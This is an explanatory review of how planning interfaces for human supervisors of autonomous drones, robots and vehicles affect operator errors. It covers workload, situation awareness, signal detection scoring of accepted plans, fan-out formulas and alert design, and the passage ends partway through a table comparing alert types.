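# Planning interfaces for human supervisors of autonomous systems: design principles and their effect on operator errors

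## What does a supervisor of an autonomous system do, and which errors can the interface cause?

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, rather than controlling it continuously. Examples include airline pilots using autopilot, power station staff, crews who direct drones and, more recently, people who give a job to an AI agent and check on its progress. The planning interface is the set of displays and controls that a supervisor uses to make, review, change or monitor the system's plan. Much of the research on designing these interfaces comes from cognitive ergonomics, the study of how tools fit human attention, memory and judgement.

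The idea of supervisory control grew out of space flight. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, trace it to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Radio delays of minutes or hours made it hard for ground controllers to steer a spacecraft in real time, so Sheridan proposed dividing control between people on the ground and computers on board. The name comes from an analogy with an office. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare the computer to staff who turn a boss's general directives into detailed actions and condense detailed results into a summary. The main difficulty with this arrangement is that a supervisor who sees and acts only through the computer may not know in detail what it is doing.

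### Five functions in one mission

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's job into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Suppose an operator at a coastguard desk has one drone and two hours of daylight to find a missing fishing boat.

Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. The operator decides to search the northern bay first and sets the latest time the drone can return. Instructing means entering that decision into the machine. The operator draws a search box on the map, sets an altitude, picks one of two routes the computer offers and presses "approve". Monitoring comes next and includes watching the automatic flight and making small adjustments, such as lowering the speed when the camera picture blurs. When fog covers the bay, the operator intervenes by stopping the search and sending the drone south. Learning happens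 afterwards, when the operator notices that the fuel estimate was too optimistic for a headwind and leaves a larger reserve next time.

These functions affect one another over different timescales. The supervisor alternates between monitoring and adjusting at very short intervals, an intervention usually leads to new instructions, and learning changes the planning only over a long period. An error in reading the speed may therefore last a few seconds, while a wrong conclusion about fuel can spoil every plan until somebody corrects it.

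Most planning interfaces serve these functions with the same few elements. A map shows where the vehicles are and where they will go, a timeline shows when their tasks occur, and a list shows the candidate plans. Status panels show fuel, position and the active mode. The mode is the state of the automation that determines how it behaves and what a given input does. An alert area shows changes.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, built a compact planning interface for the laboratory, without a timeline. Participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The map showed both routes, each vehicle's travel time and fuel use, how easily others could spot it, and hazards such as thunderstorms, which mattered only if they lay on a route. One window gave the weights of the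 three criteria, and another repeated the hazards as messages. A third presented the computer's choice as Plan A and the alternative as Plan B, and showed how much of the 60-second time limit remained. This interface was much simpler than the typical professional workstation described by Mitchell (1993) in *Cognitive Engineering Models*, which had five to eight monitors and potentially hundreds of display pages.

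According to Sheridan and Hennessy, an ideal system should give the supervisor all the information appropriate to the decision but no more, present it in the most understandable form, signal conditions that may need attention, and help with the choice by either suggesting actions or showing the likely results of each. These requirements can conflict. An alert that reveals a fault also interrupts the supervisor, and a suggested action lets the supervisor skip the comparison that might have shown the suggestion to be wrong.

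### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness is one of two concepts that recur in nearly every study of such screens. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The drone operator perceives that the fuel is at 40%, understands that the headwind is using up the reserve, and anticipates that the drone will not reach the second bay. An operator can notice the 40% reading without understanding the headwind's effect or anticipating the shortfall.

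Researchers often measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They stop a simulation and, as Gonzalez and colleagues describe, ask operators about their current perceptions, assessments and projections. In air traffic control, according to the undated guide *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, each stop begins with the controller placing all the aircraft on a map of the sector. Researchers then compare the answers with the simulator's record. An expert observer has to judge answers about the future, so the measure of projection is less objective than those of perception and assessment. Self-ratings are easier to collect, but operators cannot report what they failed to notice, and a good outcome tends to bias their ratings.

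Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. Researchers estimate it from physiological signals such as heart rate, from how much performance on a second task drops, or, most often, from ratings. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, treated workload as the burden on the operator of reaching a given level of performance. This burden depends on the person and the circumstances as well as the task. Because people may mean different things by "high workload", such as time pressure or frustration, the index has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, frustration and performance. Respondents compare every pair of scales and choose the one that matters more to their own idea of workload, and those choices weight the final average.

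Neither workload nor situation awareness can stand in for a count of errors. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and reported that workload ratings may or may not change with performance. People can do well on a hard task but be under unacceptable strain, and watching a quiet screen can be surprisingly taxing. Hart thought the field was far from a useful threshold for excessive workload that applies across different tasks, but suggested that pooling the hundreds of existing studies might help to find one. Situation awareness and workload correlated positively in some studies, negatively in others and not at all in the rest. If a new display lowers workload ratings, the work feels easier, but operators may not make fewer errors.

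### Where errors enter

The operator can first go wrong when setting the goal. Sheridan and Hennessy call an error a slip when the action fails to carry out the person's intention, and a mistake when the intention later proves inappropriate. An operator who draws the search box one bay too far north has made a slip, and a display that repeats the goal before launch ("search area: Northern Bay") gives them a chance to catch it. An operator who chose the wrong bay because they misjudged the current has made a mistake, and the same message will look correct to them because it matches what they intended.

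The supervisor then evaluates the machine's plan. If the computer left a thunderstorm out of its calculation, it may propose a route through the storm, and the operator may approve it. The supervisor can err by accepting wrong advice (misuse) or rejecting correct advice (disuse). One cause of misuse is automation bias, in which people rely on automated advice instead of finding and checking information themselves. Mitchell, drawing on the work of David Woods, warned that when a machine offers only its solution, the supervisor can do little except accept or reject it, and that it is unclear whether people are good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

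How easily a bad plan gets through depends on whether the computer needs approval to act. Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, includes one level at which the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and a neighbouring level at which it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. An inattentive operator therefore delays the mission at the first level but lets a bad plan go ahead at the second.

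Once the drone is flying, the operator's typical error is missing a change. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated operators had difficulty keeping effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. A fuel warning in small grey type is even easier to miss. The operator may also misread the mode on the status panel and, for instance, press "resume" thinking the drone is holding position when it is already flying home.

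Late intervention often follows from one of these earlier errors, but operators may also hold back because the system has always done well, because they cannot cope with the situation, or because they forget. Sheridan and Hennessy also count intervening too often as a failure. People do it when they distrust the system, do not understand what it will do if left alone, or like to be involved.

Real failures are seldom confined to one stage. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars, Patriot air-defence units successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored. They also report an unacceptable number of engagements of friendly forces, which they attribute to misclassified tracks. To stop such an engagement, an operator would have had to notice the classification, doubt it and act before the launch.

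Fatigue, training and staffing also contribute to these failures, but Sheridan and Hennessy considered good analysis and design generally more effective against them than better training or trying harder. This was the judgement of nine experts at a two-day workshop, not an experimental result, and it needs to be tested for each type of error.

### How studies score accepted and rejected plans

Plan acceptance is the easiest stage to score because the experimenter knows beforehand which plans are right. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) gave 73 students 150 missions each. A decision aid recommended the better of two vehicles on 80% of missions and the worse one on the rest. Participants knew the aid was highly reliable but not perfect.

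In a hypothetical example, a planning aid produces 100 plans, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Supervisor A accepts 90% of the right plans and 50% of the wrong ones. Supervisor B is more selective and accepts 80% of the right plans and 35% of the wrong ones.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted (correct acceptance) | 72 | 64 |
| Right plans rejected (disuse) | 8 | 16 |
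| Wrong plans rejected (correct rejection) | 10 | 13 |
| Wrong plans accepted (misuse) | 10 | 7 |
| Errors of both kinds | 18 | 23 |

B catches 13 bad plans to A's 10, but throws away 16 good ones to A's 8. To see whether B is actually better at telling the two apart, researchers borrow a measure from signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking a signal out of noise. Sensitivity, written d′, is

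d′ = z(rate of accepting right advice) − z(rate of accepting wrong advice).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 35% becomes −0.39. In this model, every plan gives the supervisor some impression of soundness, right plans give a stronger one on average, and the supervisor accepts any plan whose impression exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions from right and wrong plans, assuming both vary equally. It is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 for A and 0.84 − (−0.39) = 1.23 for B.

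The two supervisors discriminate almost equally well but differ in response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality. The usual index of bias, c, is minus the average of the two z values, and a negative c means a tendency to accept. It is −0.64 for A and −0.23 for B, so both tend to accept advice, A much more strongly.

Suppose a new display made supervisor A perform like supervisor B. A study that counted only the bad plans caught would report a 30% improvement. A study of overall accuracy would report a fall from 82% to 77%, which is worse than the 80% a supervisor would score by approving every plan unread. Both reports would be accurate, so a claim of "fewer errors" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which errors. On these numbers, B is the better supervisor only if accepting a bad plan does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting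 a good one. That seems likely for a drone that might fly into a storm, but it may not be true for a choice between two nearly equal routes.

The scores also need enough wrong plans to be reliable. A and B differ by three bad plans caught out of 20. Tatasciore and colleagues had 50 missions in each display condition, with about ten wrong recommendations per person, so a single decision could shift someone's correct-rejection rate by ten percentage points. A person who catches every wrong plan, or none, has no finite z value, so analysts adjust the rates before applying the formula. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses such adjusted rates in a study where people judged whether their teammates were human or AI.

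Labels also vary between studies. Many call a correct acceptance a "hit", but Gegoff and colleagues defined the term more strictly, counting a hit only when the participant chose the right Plan A and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes another method, in which researchers record a person's answer before showing the advice and then check whether the person switches. This distinguishes reliance from mere agreement, but it can't measure reliance when the first answer already matches the advice.

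Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied that logic to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When the AI's answer differed from a person's first judgement, people adopted it in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. In the formula, these averages give a sensitivity of only about 0.43 and a bias towards rejecting the AI's answer. None of the tasks involved supervising a vehicle, and the figures cover only cases where the person had already formed a different view. A drone operator often sees the machine's plan before forming one, and so may well be biased towards accepting it.

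## How much can one person supervise, and how does information load lead to errors?

If the operator at the coastguard desk supervises five drones instead of one, three loads grow at once. More drones can run into trouble, so the operator has less time for each problem. The screen shows more data, so a falling fuel reading is harder to find. The operator also has to remember more of what the screen leaves out, such as which drone is still waiting for permission to enter the southern bay. Each load needs its own remedy. Tidying the map, for example, will not help much if all five drones need a new route in the same minute.

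### How fan-out is calculated

Fan-out is the number of vehicles or agents one person can supervise at once. In research on ground robots, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues developed a formula for it that uses two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, apply the formula to drones that are alike and work independently of one another.

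Each drone goes through a repeating cycle. It flies alone for the neglect time and then takes up the operator's attention for the interaction time, so one cycle lasts NT + IT. The operator can spend the rest of the cycle on other drones. Fan-out is therefore the number of interactions that fit into one cycle:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

If a drone can fly unaided for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, each cycle lasts 150 seconds. An operator has time for five interactions per cycle and can therefore help five drones in turn, with the other four flying alone.

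This result assumes a perfect timetable, in which each drone needs help at the moment the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice two drones will sometimes need help together. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so the second drone has to queue. A drone also waits when it has a problem that the operator has not noticed, which they call waiting due to a loss of situation awareness. They add both delays to the formula as waiting time (WT):

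FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

An average wait of 20 seconds cuts the fan-out in the example from 5 to 120/50 + 1 = 3.4, or three drones in practice. The table shows how far two design changes could make up for the loss.

| Hypothetical case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 120 s | 30 s | 0 s | 5.0 |
| With waiting | 120 s | 30 s | 20 s | 3.4 |
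| With waiting, interaction halved | 120 s | 15 s | 20 s | 4.4 |
| With waiting, neglect time doubled | 240 s | 30 s | 20 s | 5.8 |

A designer can increase the number of vehicles one person can supervise by making each vehicle run longer unaided or making each intervention shorter, but also has to stop problems from piling up or going unseen.

Cummings and Mitchell offer the second formula as an upper limit, not a forecast. There are good reasons to stay well below it, since an operator at full fan-out works without a pause. They cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone in the example takes 30 of every 150 seconds, or 20% of the operator's time, so a 70% ceiling would allow only three drones even if none ever had to wait.

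Averages also don't show what happens when several drones need attention at once. If a squall hits all five drones together, the last one waits two minutes for its turn. Queues get longer as the fleet grows, so a waiting time measured with four drones will underestimate the wait with eight.

The formula does not account for the consequences of a mistake. A 20-second wait uses a little of a hovering drone's battery, but it could destroy a drone that is drifting towards a cliff. A short interaction is also not necessarily a good one. Cummings and Mitchell timed each interaction from when the operator selected a drone to when they sent it a solution, so a supervisor who approved every plan without reading it would have very short interaction times and a high fan-out.

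### When the plan keeps changing

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting times in a simulation with 12 people. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones professionally. Each person supervised four drones on a mission against air defences. The drones started with complete routes and targets, and the operator had to change the plan after unexpected events, arm and fire weapons within set time windows, and answer questions from a commander. Everyone did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

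The researchers also compared four scheduling aids, with three people using each. The simplest was a table of times that included the next action due for each drone. The second showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The third highlighted periods on the timeline when several drones would need the operator at the same time, and recommended changes such as postponing a target. The fourth used the timeline but armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

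More replanning led to significantly longer queues and longer periods in which a drone had a problem that the operator did not address. These unattended problems made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. They lasted 264 seconds on average, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for dealing with a drone once selected. Typically, operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area. Most of the lost time was therefore due to omissions, and faster controls would not have recovered it. The measure is somewhat rough, though, because it also includes time operators spent thinking about problems they had noticed.

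Under heavy replanning, people who used the aid that recommended schedule changes had significantly longer queues than those with the veto aid, and no shorter queues than those with only the table. Cummings and Mitchell found that when these operators had no specific task, they became fixated on removing the busy periods the computer had predicted. Each recommendation solved one conflict but sometimes created another for them to fix. While they improved the future schedule, they lost track of the drones' present condition, and large queues formed late in the session, when several difficult replans came due.

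The veto aid did best, but it still left drones waiting. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% with this aid and by up to 67% with the others. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because the veto aid took over two of the operator's jobs. Cummings and Mitchell report waiting times but not how often people let a wrong shot go ahead, so we cannot tell from the study whether the time saved came with more misuse.

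With only three people per aid, the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The fixation is more useful than the ranking, as a warning of one way a helpful display can fail. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee (2007), in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, also found mixed results in two experiments with scheduling aids. Local recommendations, about the immediate problem, worked better than global ones, about the whole schedule. Cummings and colleagues suggest that displaying such higher-level information can overload operators.

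Cummings reports the same pattern for StarVis, a display that draws current and projected schedule problems as a single figure. People performed better and had higher situation awareness with its local version, without a significant increase in workload. These findings come from one research programme, so they are not fully independent. They do suggest that an interface should not display all the consequences for the whole mission at once just because the planner can compute them. Holding back advice about later conflicts while a vehicle needs immediate attention may also help, though none of these experiments tested this.

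### Larger fleets and a second job

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested larger fleets with six experienced drone pilots. A mixed-reality headset showed each pilot a three-dimensional miniature of a city district, in which simulated drones inspected five buildings. The drones flew by themselves but sometimes lost their GPS signal and needed help. Each pilot did three seven-minute missions, one each with 5, 10 and 15 drones.

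The researchers had estimated from earlier trials that a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds and that an average intervention took about 25 seconds. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a fan-out of 10.6. This matches the formula without waiting time if the 263 seconds include the intervention itself.

The simulation stopped three times per mission for SAGAT questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, pilots' scores for knowing the drones' condition averaged 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Nearly all of the decline occurred between five and ten drones. Ten is just below the calculated limit, so pilots may have had time to serve that many, but they kept track of them less well than they did with five.

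Knowledge of the mission's progress declined less, from 0.76 to 0.71 and then 0.70, but this average combines two opposite trends. As the fleet grew, pilots became better at naming the buildings where drones were working and worse at saying how many buildings had finished surfaces. The improvement may be partly due to the question, because "all of them" is more likely to be the right answer when 15 drones are spread over five buildings.

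As fleets grew from five to fifteen drones, the total number of inspection points covered rose from about 200 to about 480, although the number per drone fell from 39.6 to 38.2 and then to 32.1. The last decline does not prove that the pilots were overloaded, because the buildings had only 532 inspection points. If each counted once, fifteen drones could not have averaged more than 35.5. Workload ratings rose from 4.2 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. With five drones, pilots rerouted individual vehicles to finish sooner, but with fifteen they mostly left the automation alone and reacted to problems.

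Xu and colleagues regard 10.6 reliable drones as the upper bound for one operator and consider five to ten more practical. Their study did not count errors such as collisions or missed warnings, so it gives no error rate for any fleet size.

A study of a smaller fleet provides better evidence on errors. In *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues, 2023), 16 people watched four simulated road vehicles, using a copy of a control station from the car-parts company Valeo and a virtual-reality version of it. They had to say a keyword when a traffic jam appeared on a vehicle's route, a battery fell to one bar or a camera picture froze, and ignore similar but harmless changes, such as a jam on another street. Each change stayed visible for five seconds, and each 15-minute session included 18 relevant changes.

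People who only monitored missed 25% of the 18 relevant changes. When they also had to drive one vehicle by remote control, they missed 51.7%. Wrong responses stayed at about 2%, and the time people took to respond to the changes they noticed rose from 3.27 to 3.46 seconds, which was not statistically significant. The extra load showed up almost entirely as omissions, which response times alone would not have revealed.

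Kalamkar and colleagues advise against having one person steer a vehicle and supervise the rest of the fleet at the same time. The fan-out formula supports this, since a vehicle that needs continuous steering has a neglect time of zero and therefore a fan-out of one. An interface could let the supervisor hand the other vehicles to a colleague before starting to steer. In FleetScape, the other drones continued automatically while the pilot flew one by hand, and could hold position or return home if they had a critical problem. This protects the drones for a while, but the pilot still has to catch up on what the other drones have been doing afterwards.

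Ratios used in practice roughly match these studies. Valeo's station handled four vehicles at once in 2023. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes a team in an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The rules allowed one supervisor, and the team usually aimed to deploy four to six ground robots. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations, by their own group and others, in which one operator controlled one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles.

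These figures depend on the job, so they don't measure a single human limit. Someone who answers an occasional request from a parked vehicle has a different job from someone who must spot a frozen camera within seconds, even if both supervise ten vehicles. Comparing two ratios requires knowing how often the vehicles need help, how long each intervention takes and how long a vehicle can safely wait.

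### How much to put on the screen

Each additional vehicle can add many values for the supervisor to monitor. In the system that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, each robot had more than 30 sensors and status values that the supervisor might need, so six robots would produce more than 180. The team had to decide which to show all the time. It gave each kind of information a fixed place, with the robots' health on the left, their tasks in the middle and a three-dimensional map on the right. During exploration, the map could expand while the status panels shrank to the most important readings.

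Clutter also depends on whether people can tell the elements apart. FleetScape used clouds of dots to show surfaces the drones had already scanned, and other marks to show planned inspection points. One pilot switched the dots off because they cluttered the view. Another confused them with the inspection points and became unsure what the drones were doing. The designers had reduced every unselected drone to a simple marker, but pilots still had trouble selecting a moving drone in a crowded area and had to look for it on the status board instead. Pilots suggested grouping the drones by building, which would shorten the list of things to watch without hiding any vehicle completely. This evidence comes from interview comments, and the researchers did not test whether less clutter would reduce errors.

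In their second experiment, Kalamkar and colleagues replaced the wall of monitors with a single 56-inch display, enlarged the camera pictures and shrank the maps. The analysis covered 20 people, whose only task was monitoring. They responded about 10% faster with the new layout and rated it more usable, but the researchers found no significant difference in missed changes or wrong responses. An additional test did not show that the error rates were equivalent, so a modest reduction in errors remains possible.

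The participants' comments suggest why a tidier screen may have mixed effects. Several liked having everything in view, but seven found it easier to concentrate with the old station, where maps, vehicle data and camera pictures each had their own monitor. Six had more trouble noticing a frozen camera when all the pictures were in a row. A layout can therefore make one kind of change easier to notice and another harder, and an average over all changes may hide this difference.

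Monitoring even a single vehicle's display can be demanding if hazards can come from many directions. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated car and a simulated drone, one at a time, while up to three other vehicles converged on the one being monitored. Hazards could appear in eight positions on one level around the car and in 14 positions on three levels around the drone. With visual displays alone, average situation awareness ratings were lower for the drone (16.0) than for the car (21.3). Workload ratings were higher for the drone, at 5.4 compared with 4.7.

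In a study by Wang and colleagues, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of hazards raised participants' awareness rating for the drone from 16.0 to 21.5, without a significant change in workload. Participants also reported the number, position and order of the hazards after each trial, but the analysis covers only their ratings. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which the questionnaire they used was more closely associated with people's confidence than with the accuracy of their knowledge. The vest may therefore have helped people find hazards, or it may only have made them feel better informed.

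The usual rule for how much data to show is to summarize every vehicle, keep each kind of information in one place, and give full detail only for the vehicle the operator selects. This rule is sensible, and the pilots' comments support parts of it, but the only controlled comparison of layouts here found that speed improved and errors did not. Designers should also plan for everything that will later compete for the same space, including bursts of alerts and explanations of the automation's reasoning.

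### What the supervisor has to remember

Removing data from the screen can give the operator more mental work. A display that contains all the necessary data can do the same, as the timetable in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment shows. To see whether two drones would need attention at the same time, the operator had to find, remember and compare several entries. The alternative display, a timeline, showed the two events one above the other. People with the timeline did not deal with drones significantly faster than people with the table, but groups of three were too small to rule out a useful benefit.

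Procedures place a different burden on memory. For the competition team that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, a mission with four robots had about 60 tasks during setup and deployment alone. In the early runs, a crew member directed the supervisor through paper checklists. New rules then cut the number of people allowed in the staging area from ten to five, so the team built a software assistant to keep track of the tasks.

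The first version reduced what the supervisor had to remember but added work, because people still had to start most tasks, carry out parts of them and confirm the result. It listed tasks in chronological order, with the next four at the top. The list became inefficient as the team added robots, especially when the supervisor had to postpone a task and return to it out of order.

In the redesigned version, each task appeared beside its robot. The software carried out many tasks without help, checked the results, retried after failures and reported what it could not fix. The supervisor still made decisions such as whether to send a robot into the cave. These lessons come from a development team's field experience, not a controlled count of forgotten steps, but they indicate that unfinished tasks and their deadlines should stay visible next to the vehicle concerned. They also indicate that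 the software should take over routine steps where it can, because giving the supervisor a button for each step only changes the kind of load.

Interruptions also add to the memory load. Cummings and Mitchell note that after switching to another drone, an operator needs time to understand its situation again. They could not measure this time because mouse clicks showed when the operator had selected a drone but not when the operator had understood the problem. An interface might shorten this time by briefly listing, beside each drone, what has changed since the operator last looked at it.

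### Too little to do

According to the fan-out formula, one person can supervise more drones if each runs for longer without help. But the supervisor then has longer stretches in which nothing happens. Cummings and Mitchell point out that boredom and complacency can reduce situation awareness during these stretches. A drone that needs help then waits just as long as it would for an operator who was too busy. Hawley and colleagues report a half-hour limit on sustained attention, which suggests that this is a risk for any fleet that seldom requires intervention.

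When the 16 participants in Kalamkar and colleagues' first experiment only had to monitor, five felt bored or underused, and the group missed a quarter of the relevant changes. Adding a driving task doubled the misses, so in that setting too much work did more harm than too little. But the screen changed about every 25 seconds, far more often than it would on a quiet night shift. The pilots in FleetScape worked for only seven minutes at a time, and the drone missions of Cummings and Mitchell ran several times faster than real ones. Experiments this short and eventful cannot show how many warnings a supervisor would miss in the fourth hour of an uneventful watch.

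Extra tasks during quiet periods can distract a supervisor. The people who kept rearranging the drones' schedule had given themselves such work, and it drew their attention away from vehicles that needed help. If designers add work to keep a supervisor alert, they should choose tasks that involve checking the vehicles' current condition, such as comparing a drone's fuel with the amount its plan predicted.

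## How should an interface draw attention to a change, and what do false alarms cost?

A supervisor can miss a change even when it is in plain view. In Kalamkar and colleagues' monitoring task, people missed a quarter of the relevant changes this way. An interface can make changes harder to miss by using colour, movement or sound, or by keeping a list of what has changed. But each of these takes attention away from something else, and people learn to doubt alerts that are often wrong.

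### Why people miss visible changes

A change on a screen normally produces a brief flicker or movement that draws the eye. According to *Supporting dynamic change detection*, a study of a decision aid for radar operators, people are likely to miss the change if their visual system fails to locate that signal. Psychologists call this change blindness. The person may have been looking elsewhere, or other things may have been moving at the same time. They can then find the change only by comparing the screen with their memory of it. If a drone's fuel reading falls from 60% to 40% while the operator is reading a message, the screen then looks the same as if the reading had been 40% all along.

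A busy person can look straight at a change without noticing it. A demanding task may also narrow someone's attention to one part of the display, which researchers call attentional tunnelling. People seldom check a place where nothing ever happens, because they don't expect anything to happen there.

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, estimated the effect of expectation by pooling experiments in realistic flight simulators. They found 34 studies in which something abnormal happened, such as an aircraft blocking the runway or a warning light coming on, and could classify 25 of them for the analysis. Overall, pilots missed 32% of the abnormal events. The researchers separated the first or only abnormal event in an experiment, which came as a surprise, from later ones, when pilots already knew that something could go wrong.

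| Where the event appeared | Missed when truly surprising | Missed when merely unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| On the cockpit displays | 41% | 41% |

Pilots missed about half as many events outside the window once they had experienced an earlier event. Earlier experience made no difference for events on the cockpit displays, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that the studies behind the two results also differed in other ways.

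The effect of location is less certain. In the table, pilots were better at noticing merely unexpected events outside the cockpit than inside. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper on the same project, covered 35 studies and reported the opposite, with 55% of events missed outside and 19% inside. Both versions give the same figures for events outside, 50% for surprising events and 23% for unexpected ones, so the effect of expectation seems more dependable.

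Wickens and colleagues also found signs of attentional tunnelling. Some of the simulators had a highway-in-the-sky display, which draws the planned route as a tunnel for the pilot to fly through. Pilots with this display missed 55% of truly surprising events outside the window, while pilots without it missed 33%. The display may have inflated the effect of expectation, because more of the studies with truly surprising events used it.

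### Predicting what people will notice

The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model of where people look, called SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Each area of a display has a certain pull on the eye, which the model calculates as a weighted sum:

pull = s × salience − f × effort + x × expectancy + v × value.

The letters s, f, x and v are weights. Salience depends mainly on how strongly an area contrasts with its background. Effort is the work of moving the eyes to the area, so it grows with the distance between displays and makes a look less likely. Expectancy is how often the information in the area changes. Value is the priority of a task multiplied by the area's relevance to that task.

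Suppose the coastguard operator's fuel reading is a small grey number in a corner of the screen. It has low salience, takes effort to look at and hardly ever changes, so the operator's only reason to check it is the value of knowing the fuel level. A designer has little control over how often fuel problems occur, but can move the number next to the drone on the map or make it turn yellow when the reserve runs low.

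Wickens and colleagues report that SEEV accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how long pilots looked at different areas in three light-aircraft studies, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. Knowing where people usually look isn't enough to predict whether they will notice a particular event, so the researchers extended the model. In the extended version, N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing), a simulated eye scans the display according to SEEV. An event then appears with its own salience, expectancy and value, and the model records how long the eye takes to land on it. If that takes more than 7.5 seconds, the event counts as missed. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each condition to obtain a miss rate.

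A simplified calculation shows why events in rarely viewed areas are easy to miss. The simulated eye makes two fixations, or brief stops, per second, so it has 15 chances to find the event. If each fixation has a 5% chance of landing on the fuel reading, the probability of missing the event is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. Raising that chance to 10% lowers the probability of a miss to 21%. The full model also includes the event's own pull on the eye, which is stronger when the eye is nearby.

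To test N-SEEV, Wickens and colleagues compared its predictions with pooled miss rates for six conditions. The conditions varied by whether the event was inside or outside the cockpit, whether it was truly surprising or merely unexpected, and whether the flight used the tunnel display. Predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within seven.

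This is encouraging but weak support. A correlation of 0.73 across six points would arise by chance about one time in ten, even if the points were independent. The researchers' only firm reason for choosing 7.5 seconds was that it best fit both an earlier experiment and these same miss rates. N-SEEV is therefore more useful for finding weak spots in a proposed display than for forecasting exact error rates. For example, it predicted that pilots using a cockpit display to keep clear of other aircraft would miss 52% of truly surprising events outside, rising to 83% if they were also dealing with an engine failure. Designers would need to check both simulated figures with real pilots.

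### Making a change more conspicuous

In the earlier experiment, published in 2004 as *Why Pilots Miss the Green Box*, Nikolic, Orr and Sarter tested how well people noticed simulated changes on a flight mode annunciator, the part of a cockpit display that names the automation's active mode. They varied the salience of the change and the clutter and layout of the display. They showed that a cue can become less noticeable when its colour resembles the surroundings or when other elements are moving. A green box that stands out on a black test screen may be easy to miss among green labels and moving dials. In *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens make the more general point that people may miss even a salient alert, because noticing it also depends on the task and the rest of the display.

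Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, compared five types of alert on a large simulated radar screen. The 30 participants worked for the French civil aviation research centre. Most were engineers, and five were air traffic controllers. Each participant guided one aircraft along a route by entering instructions. Occasionally an alert appeared on another aircraft, well away from theirs, and they had about 20 seconds to click on it. Each participant received eight alerts of each type.

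| Alert | Appearance | Missed, out of 240 | Accuracy on the guiding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Static orange-red text | 20 | No clear loss |
| Blinking colour | Text that blinked once a second | 21 | No clear loss |
| Animated box | Four yellow chevrons pulsing around the aircraft's label | 0 | No clear loss |
| Halo | Circles that closed in on the aircraft from the one being guided | 0 | Lower than with blinking text or the box |
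| Shadow mask | The rest of the radar picture dimmed and the aircraft shook | 0 | Lower than with either text alert or the box |

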